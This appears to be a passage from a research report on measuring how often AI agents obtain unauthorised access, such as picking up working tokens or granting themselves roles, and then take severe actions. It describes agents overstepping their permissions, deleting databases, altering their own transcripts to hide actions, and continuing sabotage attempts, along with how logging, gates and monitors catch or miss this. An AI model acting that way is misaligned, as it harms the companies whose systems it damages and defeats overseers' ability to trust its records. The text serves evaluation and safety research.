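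However, comparing permissions would reveal step 19 but not step 14, because reading a file changes nothing in the environment. The evaluator also needs to search everything the environment returned to the agent for working credentials. Planting a harmless credential in a few test runs will show whether the search finds it. A person then needs to review any permission change without an entry, and any entry marked "achieved" without a matching change or credential.

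#### Logs within the agent's reach

A transcript can be wrong because the agent changed it, as some agents did in July. The evaluator should collect the record through a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives, and store it on a system that allows new entries but no edits. If each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, deleting or altering an entry causes a mismatch with the next one.

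None of this is reliable if the agent becomes an administrator of the logging system. The evaluator should treat that access as disabled oversight and mark every later entry as uncertain. Comparing the transcript with the logs of the services the agent contacted can reveal tampering, if the agent couldn't change those logs too. Testers can also make a few permission changes themselves during a trial run and check that each is recorded.

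#### Keeping the outcome without the date

Qwen3Guard, one of the guardrails Gu and colleagues tested, flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs at some point but only 24.4% in time to prevent the harm. Recording only whether it raised an alarm, and not when, would make it look almost twice as useful as it was.

The order of events matters just as much when an agent creates an opportunity. The backup agent had its token long before it had a reason to delete anything, whereas the PocketOS agent looked for one only after deciding on the deletion. Both runs contain a stolen token and a deletion, so a reader needs the dates to see that revoking unused access might have saved the first company's data, while the second company had very little time to revoke anything.

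The evaluator can also use the dates to check the whole record automatically. Every severe action should have an opportunity, given or self-created, that opened before it and was still open when the agent acted. If an action has none, the evaluator has missed a creation event, dated one wrongly or left a technique off the list.

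## Estimating and reporting rates from the event record

A dated record shows when each opportunity opened, whether the agent used it and how the run ended. An evaluator can calculate rates from many such records by treating each run as a path through a few states and counting how often runs move from one state to another. Medical statisticians call this a *multi-state model*. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes a version with three states (healthy, ill and dead), in which a healthy person may fall ill and later die, or may die without having been ill.

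### The states of a run

Describing an agent's run requires five states: *no opportunity*, *given opportunity*, *self-created opportunity*, *severe action* and *ended*. A run has ended when the agent finishes it or gives up, or when someone stops it.

The model stops tracking a run once it reaches "severe action" or "ended". Until then, a run can return to an earlier state. For example, if an engineer revokes the token that the backup agent found, the run returns to "no opportunity". A run can't go straight from "no opportunity" to "severe action", because the agent must first be able to take the action. This differs from models of illness and death, in which a healthy person can die without falling ill.

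A *transition rate* is the share of runs in one state just before a step that move to another given state at that step. For example, if 200 runs have no opportunity just before step 14, and the agent picks up a working token at that step in 4 of them, the transition rate from "no opportunity" to "self-created opportunity" is 2%.

Researchers have applied simpler models of this kind to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks a single event, an agent's first claim of a reward, by the step at which it occurs in a 20-step episode. The model in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) has three main endings: the agent completes the task with approval, stops safely, or causes an effect outside its permitted scope. It has no state for an agent that holds dangerous access but hasn't used it, so an evaluator studying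 self-created opportunities has to add one.

### Competing events

An opportunity can end when the agent takes a severe action or loses its access, or when the run finishes. Statisticians call these *competing events* because once one has happened, the agent can no longer use that opportunity.

Bouke gives a formula for this situation when the chances are the same at every step. Applied to an opportunity, it becomes:

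**use rate within K steps = (s / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]**

Here, s is the chance per step that the agent takes a severe action, and h is the chance per step that the opportunity ends in any way, including a severe action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 1% and that there is a further 4% chance per step that the agent loses access or the run ends, so h is 5%. The use rate within 25 steps is then 14.5%. An evaluator who ignored the competing events would calculate 1 − 0.99^25, or 22.2%.

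If the company revokes unused access sooner, and the 4% rises to 9%, the use rate falls to 9.3%, even though the agent is still just as likely to take a severe action at any step while it has access. A use rate therefore depends on both the agent's behaviour and how long people let it keep its access.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) sorted the steps of 357 runs into five levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated", and estimated the chance of moving between levels. Their model has no state for runs that end, so in it every agent eventually commits a violation. In the recorded runs, 186 of the 357 (52%) contained one. They caution that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the useful figure is the chance of a violation within the expected length of a task.

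Competing events don't always matter this much. In a study of antidepressant prescriptions among women with breast cancer, *Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models* found that allowing for deaths barely changed the estimated chance of starting medication, because death was not a strong competing event. The effect could be large for agents, because many runs end soon after the agent gets the access it needed for its task.

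An agent that finishes its task without using its access has passed up the opportunity. But if the evaluator stops the run at step 50, the agent might have used the access at step 51. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing the task, so readers of those 79 can't tell which runs were cut off.

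When runs have different cut-offs, the *Aalen–Johansen estimator* handles both problems. It calculates the transition rates at each step from only the runs still under observation, then combines them into the chance of reaching each state by a given step. If every run has the same limit, the estimate at that limit is the share of runs that reached the state, so simple fractions are enough in the next example.

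The evaluator should also record attempts to stop that fail. Bouke cites an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. If the record listed only how the run ended, it would look as though the agent had never tried to stop.

### What 400 runs can show

In an invented example, an evaluator observes 400 runs without a given opportunity, each with a limit of 50 steps. The agent creates an opportunity in 60 runs and takes a severe action in 3 of those 60. The creation rate is 60/400, or 15%. The use rate is 3/60, or 5%, and the severe-action rate across all 400 runs is 3/400, or 0.75%.

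Another 400 runs would give somewhat different counts, so each rate needs an interval. The *Wilson interval* works reasonably well for small counts. For a rate p observed in n cases, its limits are:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

With z = 1.96, this gives 95% intervals of 11.8–18.8% for the creation rate, 1.7–13.7% for the use rate and 0.26–2.2% for the severe-action rate. The creation rate estimate is fairly precise, but the upper limit for the use rate is about eight times the lower limit.

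If none of the 400 runs contains a severe action, the evaluator still can't conclude that the rate is zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no severe actions. For n cases, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives 4.9% per creation event for the 60 events and 0.75% per run for the 400 runs.

Splitting the same runs into two stages adds no information, so it doesn't tighten the bound on the severe-action rate. Multiplying the creation rate of 15% by the bound of 4.9% gives 0.73%, which is barely lower than 0.75%, and even this small gain comes from treating the creation rate as exactly 15%. Using the top of its interval, 18.8%, gives 0.92%. A tighter bound would require extra trials that begin after creation, for example from saved states.

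### Time at risk

The 5% use rate doesn't show how long the agents had to use their access. Suppose that, on average, 25 of a run's 50 steps remain after the creation event, and nobody revokes any access. The 60 agents then had a severe action within reach for a total of 1,500 steps. This is their *time at risk*. Three severe actions in 1,500 steps is a rate of 2 per 1,000. (The 95% interval is about 0.4 to 5.8, assuming that the events are independent and the rate is constant.)

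Dividing by all 3,000 steps in those runs would give 1 per 1,000 instead of 2, because half of the steps came before the agent had access. Steps after the agent loses access don't belong in the total either. If 20 of the agents had lost access 10 steps before the end, the total would fall by 200 steps and the rate would be 3 in 1,300, or 2.3 per 1,000.

Medical researchers have made the same mistake for decades. They call the wrongly counted period *immortal time*, which *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* defines as a period in which, by design, the outcome cannot occur. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives an example from Ontario, where researchers followed 22,620 patients who had been in hospital with a lung disease. The researchers counted patients as users of an inhaled steroid if the patients filled a prescription within 90 days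 of leaving hospital, and found that users had a 29% lower risk of death. But a patient who filled the prescription on day 80 had to survive until day 80 to count as a user, so users would have shown a lower risk of death even if the drug did nothing.

An agent that creates access at step 40 must have kept working for 40 steps. Runs with a creation event therefore tend to be longer than runs without one, even if access has no effect on how long an agent continues.

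A single rate per 1,000 steps can also hide when the danger occurs. *The hazard of using the Poisson model to cope with immortal time* warns that dividing events by time assumes a constant event rate. Suppose all three severe actions happened within five steps of creation, so that the rate was 10 per 1,000 in the 300 at-risk steps closest to creation and zero in the other 1,200. Revoking access after ten steps would have prevented none of them, although the average rate of 2 per 1,000 suggests that it would have helped. The evaluator should therefore report the rate separately for the first few steps after creation.

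The simplest multi-state models assume that what happens next depends only on the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori rejected this assumption for their runs using a statistical test. Their model predicted an agent's next level of risk correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level, and 83.6% of the time when it also used the previous two. Keeping given and self-created opportunities in separate states preserves an important part of the agent's history, but not all of it.

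### Repeated events and mixed tasks

The rates in the 400-run example count each run once. If all three severe actions had occurred in the same run, the severe-action rate would be 1/400, or 0.25%, and the use rate would be 1/60, or 1.7%. Three deletions by one agent are much weaker evidence about how agents usually behave than one deletion by each of three agents. The 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests likewise count as 10 affected runs.

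Unsafe events in the same run often have a common cause, such as a bad plan. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and other tools, found that evidence of unsafe behaviour was rarely limited to one stage of a run. Treating such events as independent therefore makes confidence intervals too narrow. For example, Tripathi and colleagues report that their control software intervened on 798 of 842 unsafe events, or 94.8%. Assuming independence gives an interval of 93.1–96.1%, but the events came from 612 runs, and the software may have handled several events in the same run in the same way. The paper gives no interval and lists uncertainty estimates as future work.

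*Bootstrapping* whole runs allows for the possibility that events in the same run are related. The evaluator draws 400 runs at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn run keeps all its events. The evaluator then recalculates the rate, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

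Runs of the same task can also have similar outcomes. Suppose the 400 runs consist of 40 tasks with 10 runs each, and the 60 creation events come from 6 tasks in which the agent creates access every time. The sample is then effectively 40 tasks, 6 of which have creation events, and the interval is 7.1–29.1% instead of 11.8–18.8%. The evaluator should therefore resample whole tasks instead of single runs. *AURA-Eval* used 10,000 clustered resamples to check that agents acted unsafely more often when a task had no safe route to completion, and the difference held for all 20 models.

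Bootstrapping fails when no severe actions were observed, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. The upper-bound formula still works if n is the number of independent cases. If runs of the same task always turned out alike, n would be 40 instead of 400, and the bound would be 7.2% instead of 0.75%. The correct bound will usually lie between these two, so many runs on a few tasks are weaker evidence of a low rate than the same number of independent runs.

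Combining different kinds of task can even reverse a comparison. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, agents at the "mild" level of risk had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for agents at the "critical" level, because many of the mild cases came from research and communication tasks, where every run contained a violation. Within each type of task, higher levels of risk led to more violations. The labels were based on which tools an agent used, not on what an email contained, so some of the violations may have been harmless. An evaluator should report creation and use rates separately for each type of task when there are enough runs.

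Counting runs doesn't measure how much damage each one does. Nagaraj and Lee show that multiplying the probability, severity and reach of a harmful action gives the expected harm only when such actions are rare. If one run can contain several, the evaluator needs to adjust the estimate upwards. The record should therefore include the number of severe actions in each affected run, even though the severe-action rate doesn't use it.

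### A table for reporting the results

To complete the invented example, suppose the evaluator also observed 100 runs with a given opportunity, and the agent took a severe action in 2 of them. In the 400 runs without a given opportunity, the agent tried to create one in 90 and succeeded in 60.

| Figure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given-opportunity rate | 100 of 500 runs | 20% | 16.7–23.7% |
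| Attempted creation, successful or not | 90 of 400 runs | 22.5% | 18.7–26.8% |
| Achieved creation (the creation rate) | 60 of 400 runs | 15% | 11.8–18.8% |
| Use rate, given opportunities | 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.6–7.0% |
| Use rate, self-created opportunities | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1.7–13.7% |
| Severe-action rate | 5 of 500 runs | 1% | 0.43–2.3% |

These intervals assume independent runs, so an evaluator who repeated tasks would need to use clustered intervals instead. Disabled oversight needs a separate row because it isn't part of the creation rate.

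Attempted and achieved creation need separate rows because controls can stop an agent that keeps trying. Bouke cites one study in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, an agent attempted them in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. Counting only successes would make the second agent look much better behaved, although it tried more often. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

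The table also needs a note that lists the severe actions and states the limit k on how many steps away an opportunity can be, the maximum run length and what counts as a step. Bouke found 17 different units in use, from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time. Run length matters because an agent with more steps has more chances to do harm. In Bouke's example, two agents are each as likely to complete their task as to cause an out-of-scope effect at any step. The chance of each outcome is 1% per step for the first agent and 10% for the second, so over ten steps the first causes such an effect in about 9% of runs and the second in 45%.

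The note should also state whether the agent knew its step limit. Of the 102 evaluations, 90 did not state this. An agent that knows it has three steps left may behave differently, so its rates may not hold under another limit.

#### Which figure to use for which decision

For a release decision, the main figure is the severe-action rate, especially the top of its interval. A company that expects 1,000 runs a day should plan for about 10 with a severe action, and perhaps as many as 23. It should also adjust the estimate for its own conditions. If only 5% of its ordinary runs have a given opportunity, instead of 20%, the estimate falls to 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 15% × 5%, or about 0.8%. This assumes the other rates stay the same, which the company would have to check.

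For a *permissions decision*, the most useful figure is the achieved creation rate, broken down by the kind of access and where the agent got it. If 45 of the 60 creation events began with a token in a shared folder, removing such tokens is the obvious place to start. The 30 runs in which every attempt failed show how much the existing controls prevent. To decide how quickly to revoke unused access, the company also needs the rate of severe actions by number of steps since creation.

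For a *comparison of training methods*, evaluators should give each model the same tasks and permissions and compare attempted creation first, because the controls affect it less than achieved creation. Changes in creation also take far fewer runs to detect than changes in severe actions. For an 80% chance of detecting that training has halved the rate, at the 5% significance level, evaluators need about 275 runs of each model for a creation rate of 15% and about 6,200 for a severe-action rate of 0.75%. But fewer opportunities don't guarantee less harm, so the final judgment should rest on the severe-action rate. The use rate alone can mislead, as it ranked models A, B and C in the wrong order.

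### Whether the severe-action rate is enough

There is a good case for reporting only the severe-action rate. It measures the harm people want to prevent, and anyone can check it by looking for a short list of results. The other figures depend on the step limit and the assumed level of skill, which two careful evaluators could set differently. A developer could also choose the most flattering figure from a long table. As the 400 runs showed, splitting the data doesn't make the estimate of overall risk more precise.

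These are good reasons to put the severe-action rate first, but some very different agents can have the same rate. Suppose two models each complete 400 runs without a severe action. One never creates an opportunity, and the other creates one in each of 60 runs. Both have an upper bound of 0.75% on the severe-action rate, so they would look equally safe in a report with only that figure. Yet the second model has held dangerous access 60 times, and its severe-action rate could rise if its tasks became longer or gave it more reason to use that access. The evaluator can reduce the risk of selective reporting by setting the table's rows and definitions before the first run and publishing every row.

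## Experiments that separate the effect of access from the tendency to obtain it

The rates in the event record describe what agents did with the access they had. They don't show whether the access led to the severe actions (Heckman's "state dependence") or whether an agent mostly seeks access in runs that were going badly anyway ("heterogeneity"). To find out, a tester has to intervene in the run. The table lists four ways to do so.

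| Design | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give access at random | How much access changes the severe-action rate across all runs | How often the agent would get access by itself, and whether taking it changes how the agent behaves |
| Let an attempt appear to succeed, but make the access do nothing | How agents that sought access behave when they believe they have it | What happens after the agent notices that the access does nothing |
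| Rerun from the state saved at a creation event | What the access leads to in runs that really reach it | Runs in which the agent never gets access |
| Keep the access but remove its history from the agent's context | Whether the agent's record of how it got the access affects its use | Which of the things removed made the difference |

### Giving access at random

Suppose a tester gives the backup agent a working administrator token at the start of a randomly chosen half of its runs. Apart from chance differences, the two halves contain the same mix of tasks, so any other difference in their rates of severe actions is an effect of the access.

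Model A, from the earlier example, creates an opportunity in 10% of the runs that start without one and uses 20% of those opportunities, so 2% of these runs contain a severe action. (All figures for models A and B are invented.) Suppose that 5% of runs contain a severe action when A receives the token. If the 10% of runs in which A would have taken access anyway still have a use rate of 20%, they account for 2 of the 5 percentage points. The other 3 points come from the remaining 90% of runs, so the use rate there is about 3.3%. From the log alone, we could only infer that the severe-action rate would be between 2% and 92% if A had access in every run.

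This calculation assumes that an agent treats a token it was given the same way as one it took. Taking the token might make the agent more willing to break the next rule, but granting tokens at random can't test that.

FORGE-BENCH, a simulation built by Ying and colleagues, is a detailed example of testers giving an agent access. The testers switch three things on or off: urgency in the instructions, the operator's prohibitions in the agent's context, and a forbidden action that the agent could carry out. The 1,800 runs covered five models and 16 domains, from sorting a mailbox to restoring a cloud service. The testers tried all eight combinations in six domains, then the riskiest one in the other ten.

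| Domains | Prohibitions in context | Forbidden action available | Loss of control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six | Yes | No | 0 of 300 | 0–1.3% |
| First six | Yes | Yes | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 6.5–13.2% |
| First six | No | No | 0 of 300 | 0–1.3% |
| First six | No | Yes | 165 of 300 (55%) | 49.3–60.5% |
| Other ten | No | Yes | 155 of 250 (62%) | 55.8–67.8% |
| Other ten | Yes | Yes | 0 of 250 | 0–1.5% |

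"Loss of control" here means an unauthorised effect outside the agent, which can be much milder than a severe action.

The last two rows come from a paired test that changed only the prohibitions and kept the tasks, tools, urgency and forbidden action the same. The remaining 100 runs tested whether shortening the agent's history was itself the problem. In four of the ten domains, agents lost control in none of the runs when the summary kept the prohibitions and in 87% when it omitted them. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the prohibitions were missing and the forbidden action was available.

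#### Why one test gave 9.3% and the other 0%

Two rows of the table describe agents that could both read their prohibitions and break them. They broke them in 9.3% of runs in the first six domains and in none in the other ten. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the intervals are so far apart. Urgency doesn't explain the gap either, because all 250 runs in the ten domains were urgent, compared with only half of the 300 runs in the first six.

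According to the published counts, the whole difference comes from one domain, artifact recovery. The agent has to recover a missing file using only its own lab's resources, and must report the task as blocked if the documented checks fail. Agents lost control in 78 of the 200 runs in this domain. Only 50 of the 200 runs combined missing prohibitions with an available forbidden action, so at least 28 of the violations must have happened with the prohibitions in place. Since all six domains together had only 28 such violations, the other five had none in 250 runs, the same as the ten later domains.

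Restoring the prohibitions eliminated the failures in 15 of the 16 domains, not in all of them as Ying and colleagues conclude. The exception was artifact recovery, where DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 each lost control in all 10 runs even though they could read the prohibitions, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 8 of 10. The other two models never did.

Ying and colleagues label this domain "path exhaustion", meaning that the agent runs out of permitted ways to get the file. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position. Evidence from one domain is weak, but it suggests that a test of given access should include tasks the agent can't complete legitimately. The 9.3% also depends heavily on the choice of domains. If one domain in twelve had been of this kind, instead of one in six, the figure would have been about 4.7%.

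#### Who supplied the opportunity

In FORGE-BENCH, the environment supplied the forbidden tool in some runs, and agents in the other runs had no way to get it. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of access, but it doesn't measure how often agents create opportunities themselves. The 55% is the rate at which agents used opportunities they were given. An evaluator who applied it to an agent that had stolen its access would be assuming that the theft had no bearing on how likely the agent was to use that access.

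### Access that appears to work

The second design compares only agents that try to get access. When the backup agent uses the token to grant itself the write role, the service openly refuses in a randomly chosen half of the runs. In the other half, the service reports success but changes nothing, and if the agent later tries to delete the database, the service reports that it has done so. Since all of these agents tried to get access, a different tendency to seek it can't explain a difference in what they do next.

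Suppose A tries to obtain the role in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the tester counts how often it later mutes an alert, which it could do with or without the role. A mutes an alert in 4 of the 50 runs where the attempt is refused (8%), 12 of the 50 where it appears to succeed (24%), and 9 of the 900 with no attempt (1%). The 16-point difference between the first two groups is the effect of believing that the attempt worked. The gap between 1% and 8% could arise because A was already more likely to mute alerts in the runs where it sought access, or because making the attempt changed its behavior.

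Computer security specialists have long used false credentials to catch intruders. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes "honeywords", decoy passwords that an organisation plants among real ones so that it learns of a theft when someone tries one. The paper adds that few studies compare such deceptions with a control that has no decoy but is otherwise equally well protected. A tester needs that control too, because an unusually tempting token could raise the creation rate above its level in an ordinary system.

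An agent with only apparent access usually discovers soon that the access isn't real. The backup agent wants the write role so that it can repair a backup, and when the next backup fails, it will see that the repair had no effect. The tester can delay this discovery by simulating more of the system's responses, but should exclude what the agent does after those responses become inconsistent, because it may then be reacting to the deception.

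### Rerunning from a saved state

A saved-state rerun restores the environment and the agent's context to a recorded step, then lets the run continue from there. The tester can restore the backup agent to just after it picks up the token at step 14, then leave the token working in some continuations and revoke it in others. The continuations being compared share the same task, the same first 14 steps and any plan the agent has already made. If the agent takes a severe action in 20% of continuations with a working token and 3% with a revoked one, the working token accounts for 17 of the 20 percentage points. The other 3 come from continuations in which the agent finds another way in. Restoring the run to step 13 would instead measure how often the agent takes the token when it gets the same chance again.

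Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how well such reruns predict an agent's real behaviour after a company adds a gate to it. A second model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and a *retry gate* refuses any action that scores above a threshold but lets the agent try something else. The company's existing log contains no refusals, so it can't show what the agent would do after one. An evaluator studying creation events has the same problem, because a log of what an agent did with a token doesn't show what it would have done without the token.

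The log contained 7,200 runs, and the researchers had saved the sandbox before each high-scoring step. They considered two gates and decided in advance to approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, allowing for sampling error. Harm meant breaking any of four sandbox rules, so it was usually much less serious than a severe action.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
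|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate with the gate running live | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to make either decision, because both ranges include 25%. The reruns were enough to make both, and live tests led to the same decisions. Guessing that each refusal would end the run was less reliable. It gave harm rates 4.3 and 6.5 points too low, because agents often broke a rule after being refused.

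The reruns used about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to reach both decisions reliably. Producing the log took another 102,779 calls, so for a company without one, the live test would have taken slightly less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. Reruns save calls when the log and saved states already exist, as they will for an evaluator who has kept the event record.

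#### Recording when the harm happened

Zhao and colleagues also studied a *stopping gate*, which ends the run at the first high-scoring action. A gate that would stop a run at step 2 prevents harm at step 3 but not at step 1. A log that records only whether a run contained harm does not distinguish these cases. In one set of 300 runs, the upper bound on the harm rate with the gate was 6.4% when the researchers knew the timing of each harm and 15.9% when they did not.

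Someone deciding whether to revoke access at the creation event needs the same information, because revoking it then would not have prevented a severe action that came earlier, perhaps through an opportunity the agent was given. A tester who restores a run to step 14 also has to exclude any harm that had already occurred by then, or every continuation will appear to have caused it.

#### Imperfect restoration

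A restored run can differ from the original in ways that affect what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues derive a limit on how much difference the method can tolerate. Let w be the share of runs that depend on reruns, γ the largest amount by which faulty restoration can change the probability of any outcome, and ζ the gap between the true harm rate and the ceiling. If w × γ is at least as large as ζ, no number of reruns can reliably show that the rate is below the ceiling.

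For gate 2, w is about 39% and the gap is about 9 points, so an error of roughly 23% would make the method fail. Smaller errors matter when events are rare. Model A creates access in 10% of its runs and has a severe-action rate of 2.0%. If the company's ceiling is 2.5%, an error of 5% is enough to make the method fail.

The researchers checked restoration by comparing files, and all 3,961 reruns for the two gates were valid. In an earlier version of the experiment, all 10 attempts to restore a run partway through failed the checks. Comparing files can miss differences that matter to an agent with stolen access, because a sandbox could contain all the right files even though the token has expired, a login session has closed or another service has changed its password. In all four comparisons between reruns and live runs, the harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher in the live runs. For the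 two gates above, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero, so the reruns probably understated the harm slightly.

Even so, testing from a saved state can be much more accurate than testing from a fresh start. In another test, one agent worked on a task and a second agent took over its workspace. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of real handovers, about 11.8% of runs from a saved copy of the workspace, and 17.8% of runs from a clean workspace. Giving an agent access at the start of a fresh task could cause the same kind of error, because the agent would have the access without the surroundings in which it normally gets it. These results come from two models of one family, mostly in a single sandbox, so the size of the errors may differ elsewhere.

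### Keeping the access and removing its history

A rerun with a working token does not show how much the use rate depends on the agent knowing how it got the token. In the fourth design, the tester restores the environment exactly but replaces the agent's history with a short neutral summary. The summary describes the task, the progress so far, the operator's prohibitions and the account's administrator rights, but not how the account got those rights.

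FORGE-BENCH shows that the prohibitions have to stay in the summary. If the summary omitted them along with the rest of the history, the use rate might rise sharply, and the tester would be measuring the effect of missing prohibitions.

Substituting meaningless text for an agent's history can also change its behaviour. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how agents drift from their assigned goals, researchers replaced an agent's earlier messages, tool calls and results with random text. The agents drifted more when the history contained more of this text. The researchers concluded that the agents were imitating the pattern in their context, even though it was meaningless.

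A third version of the run helps show which part of the history matters. Suppose A takes a severe action in 20% of continuations with its full history and 12% with the neutral summary. The tester then adds one sentence to the summary, saying that the agent found the token in an old script and used it, and the rate rises to 18%. That sentence therefore accounts for 6 of the 8 percentage points, and something else in the history, such as an earlier plan, accounts for the other 2. *AURA-Eval* uses a similar method. It has models continue a recorded run from a fixed point and changes one source of risk at a time, while preserving the run's structure and the other properties its developers have reviewed.

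### Swapping the models

A tester can also use saved states to compare two models in the same situations. Model B, the safety-trained version of A, creates an opportunity in 2% of the runs that start without one and uses 60% of those opportunities. Its severe-action rate in these runs is therefore 1.2%, compared with 2.0% for A. The two models' opportunities come from different runs, so the tester saves the states in which each model has just created access and lets both models continue from all of them.

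| | A continues | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| From A's saved states | 20% | 15% |
| From B's saved states | 65% | 60% |

B is less prone than A to severe actions in both sets of states. Its overall use rate is higher only because it creates access in much more dangerous situations.

The event counts couldn't rule out that training left B with a habit of continuing once it had taken the first forbidden step. If that habit were the main reason for B's high use rate, B should use the access more often than A from the same states. In the swap, B uses it less often. However, A took the first forbidden step in A's states, so B's habit might not appear there.

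#### Dividing the improvement

The severe-action rate fell by 0.8 points. To find out how much of this came from creating less access and how much from using it less, multiply each use rate by the creation rate of the model whose states they are:

| | A continues | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A creates the access | 10% × 20% = 2.0% | 10% × 15% = 1.5% |
| B creates the access | 2% × 65% = 1.3% | 2% × 60% = 1.2% |

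How much of the drop from 2.0% to 1.2% is attributed to each change depends on which comes first. If the first change is to how the access is used, the rate falls to 1.5%, and changing how it is created then lowers it to 1.2%, so 0.5 points come from less use and 0.3 from less creation. If the first change is to how the access is created, the rate falls to 1.3%, and changing how it is used then lowers it to 1.2%, so 0.7 points come from less creation and 0.1 from less use.

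The order matters because the two improvements partly overlap. Better behaviour with access prevents a larger number of severe actions when access is common, and preventing access has a larger effect when the agent would have misused it more often. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two results, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This attributes 0.5 points to creating access less often and 0.3 to using it less often. A report should include the results from both orders as well as the average, to show how much the split depends on the method.

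"Less creation" includes changes in both the amount and the kind of access. B creates access in a fifth as many runs as A, but those runs are more dangerous. If B's states had been as mild as A's, the fall would have been larger.

Without the swap, an evaluator who averaged the two orders using only the models' own use rates would attribute a 3.2-point fall in the rate to less creation and a 2.4-point rise to more use. The total would still be a fall of 0.8 points, but the evaluator would wrongly conclude that training had made B worse at handling access.

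B's creation rate has to be measured in new runs because it can't be determined from A's log. Zhao and colleagues repeated 99 logged runs with the same inputs and random seeds, and the original model reproduced all of them while a new model reproduced none.

#### One model's history in another's context

When B continues from A's saved state, its context contains a long record of A's actions that appear to be B's own. This can bias the results in either direction.

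B may follow A's example. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, while messages urged them to put the environment first. Newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. If B copies A in this way, the 15% overestimates what B would do after reaching the same state by itself.

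B may instead notice that the history isn't its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took runs in which another model had begun seriously harmful actions and asked Claude Opus 4.5 at the end whether it had written the earlier turns. It correctly said no in 88% of cases. The test included no comparable runs that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so it doesn't show how often the model would wrongly deny writing its own turns. If B recognises A's work and becomes more cautious, the 15% is too low.

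A model's answers can also depend on unintended features of the test. In coding runs, software that reloaded old messages added hidden formatting tags to some of them, and Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue. Some models were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. Checking whether B comments on the replaced turns isn't enough, because Wang and colleagues found that models almost never mentioned them when only asked to continue. In a separate test of harmless preferences, Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign.

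The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* shows that the two kinds of evidence can differ. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged research spontaneously. When given the start of a sabotage attempt by a separate model, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute calls the continuation results less direct evidence because the models might never meet such situations in practice.

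An error of this kind could reverse the conclusion about B. If its true use rate in A's states were 25% instead of 15%, the average over the two orders would attribute a fall of 1.0 point to less creation and a rise of 0.2 points to more use. The tester can look for such errors in three ways:

- Reload A's states for A as well, using the same software. If A's use rate is no longer about 20%, the reloading has changed its behaviour.
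- Repeat the swap with the neutral summary from the fourth design, so that neither model sees A's messages. If B's rate stays near 15%, A's history probably has little effect on it.
- Ask B whether the earlier steps were its own, but only after the continuation ends, and report the use rate separately for the cases where it says they were not. Wang and colleagues found that warning models beforehand made them resist inserted text more often and also raise more false alarms.

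### How many continuations to run

Creation events are rare. A needs about ten full runs to produce one state, and B needs about fifty. The tester can partly compensate by running many continuations from each saved state. This makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a point, because the added continuations don't include what would have happened in states that the tester never saved.

With N parent runs, one saved state from each and m continuations per state, the standard error of the use rate p is:

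**√{ p(1 − p)/N × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] }**

Here, ρ measures how similar the continuations from one state are. It is 0 if the state makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if all continuations from a state end the same way. Suppose A's 1,000 runs produce 100 saved states, its use rate is 20%, and ρ is 0.3.

| Continuations per state | Total continuations | 95% margin, clustered by parent run | 95% margin if all were independent |
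|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | ±7.8 points | ±7.8 points |
| 5 | 500 | ±5.2 points | ±3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | ±4.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | ±4.5 points | ±1.8 points |
| No limit | – | ±4.3 points | 0 |

The first five continuations from each situation narrow the margin of error a lot, but the next fifteen narrow it only slightly more. An evaluator who treated all 2,000 continuations as independent runs would report a margin less than half as wide as it should be. As the evaluator added more continuations, the reported margin would shrink toward zero, even though the use rate was still estimated from only 100 situations.

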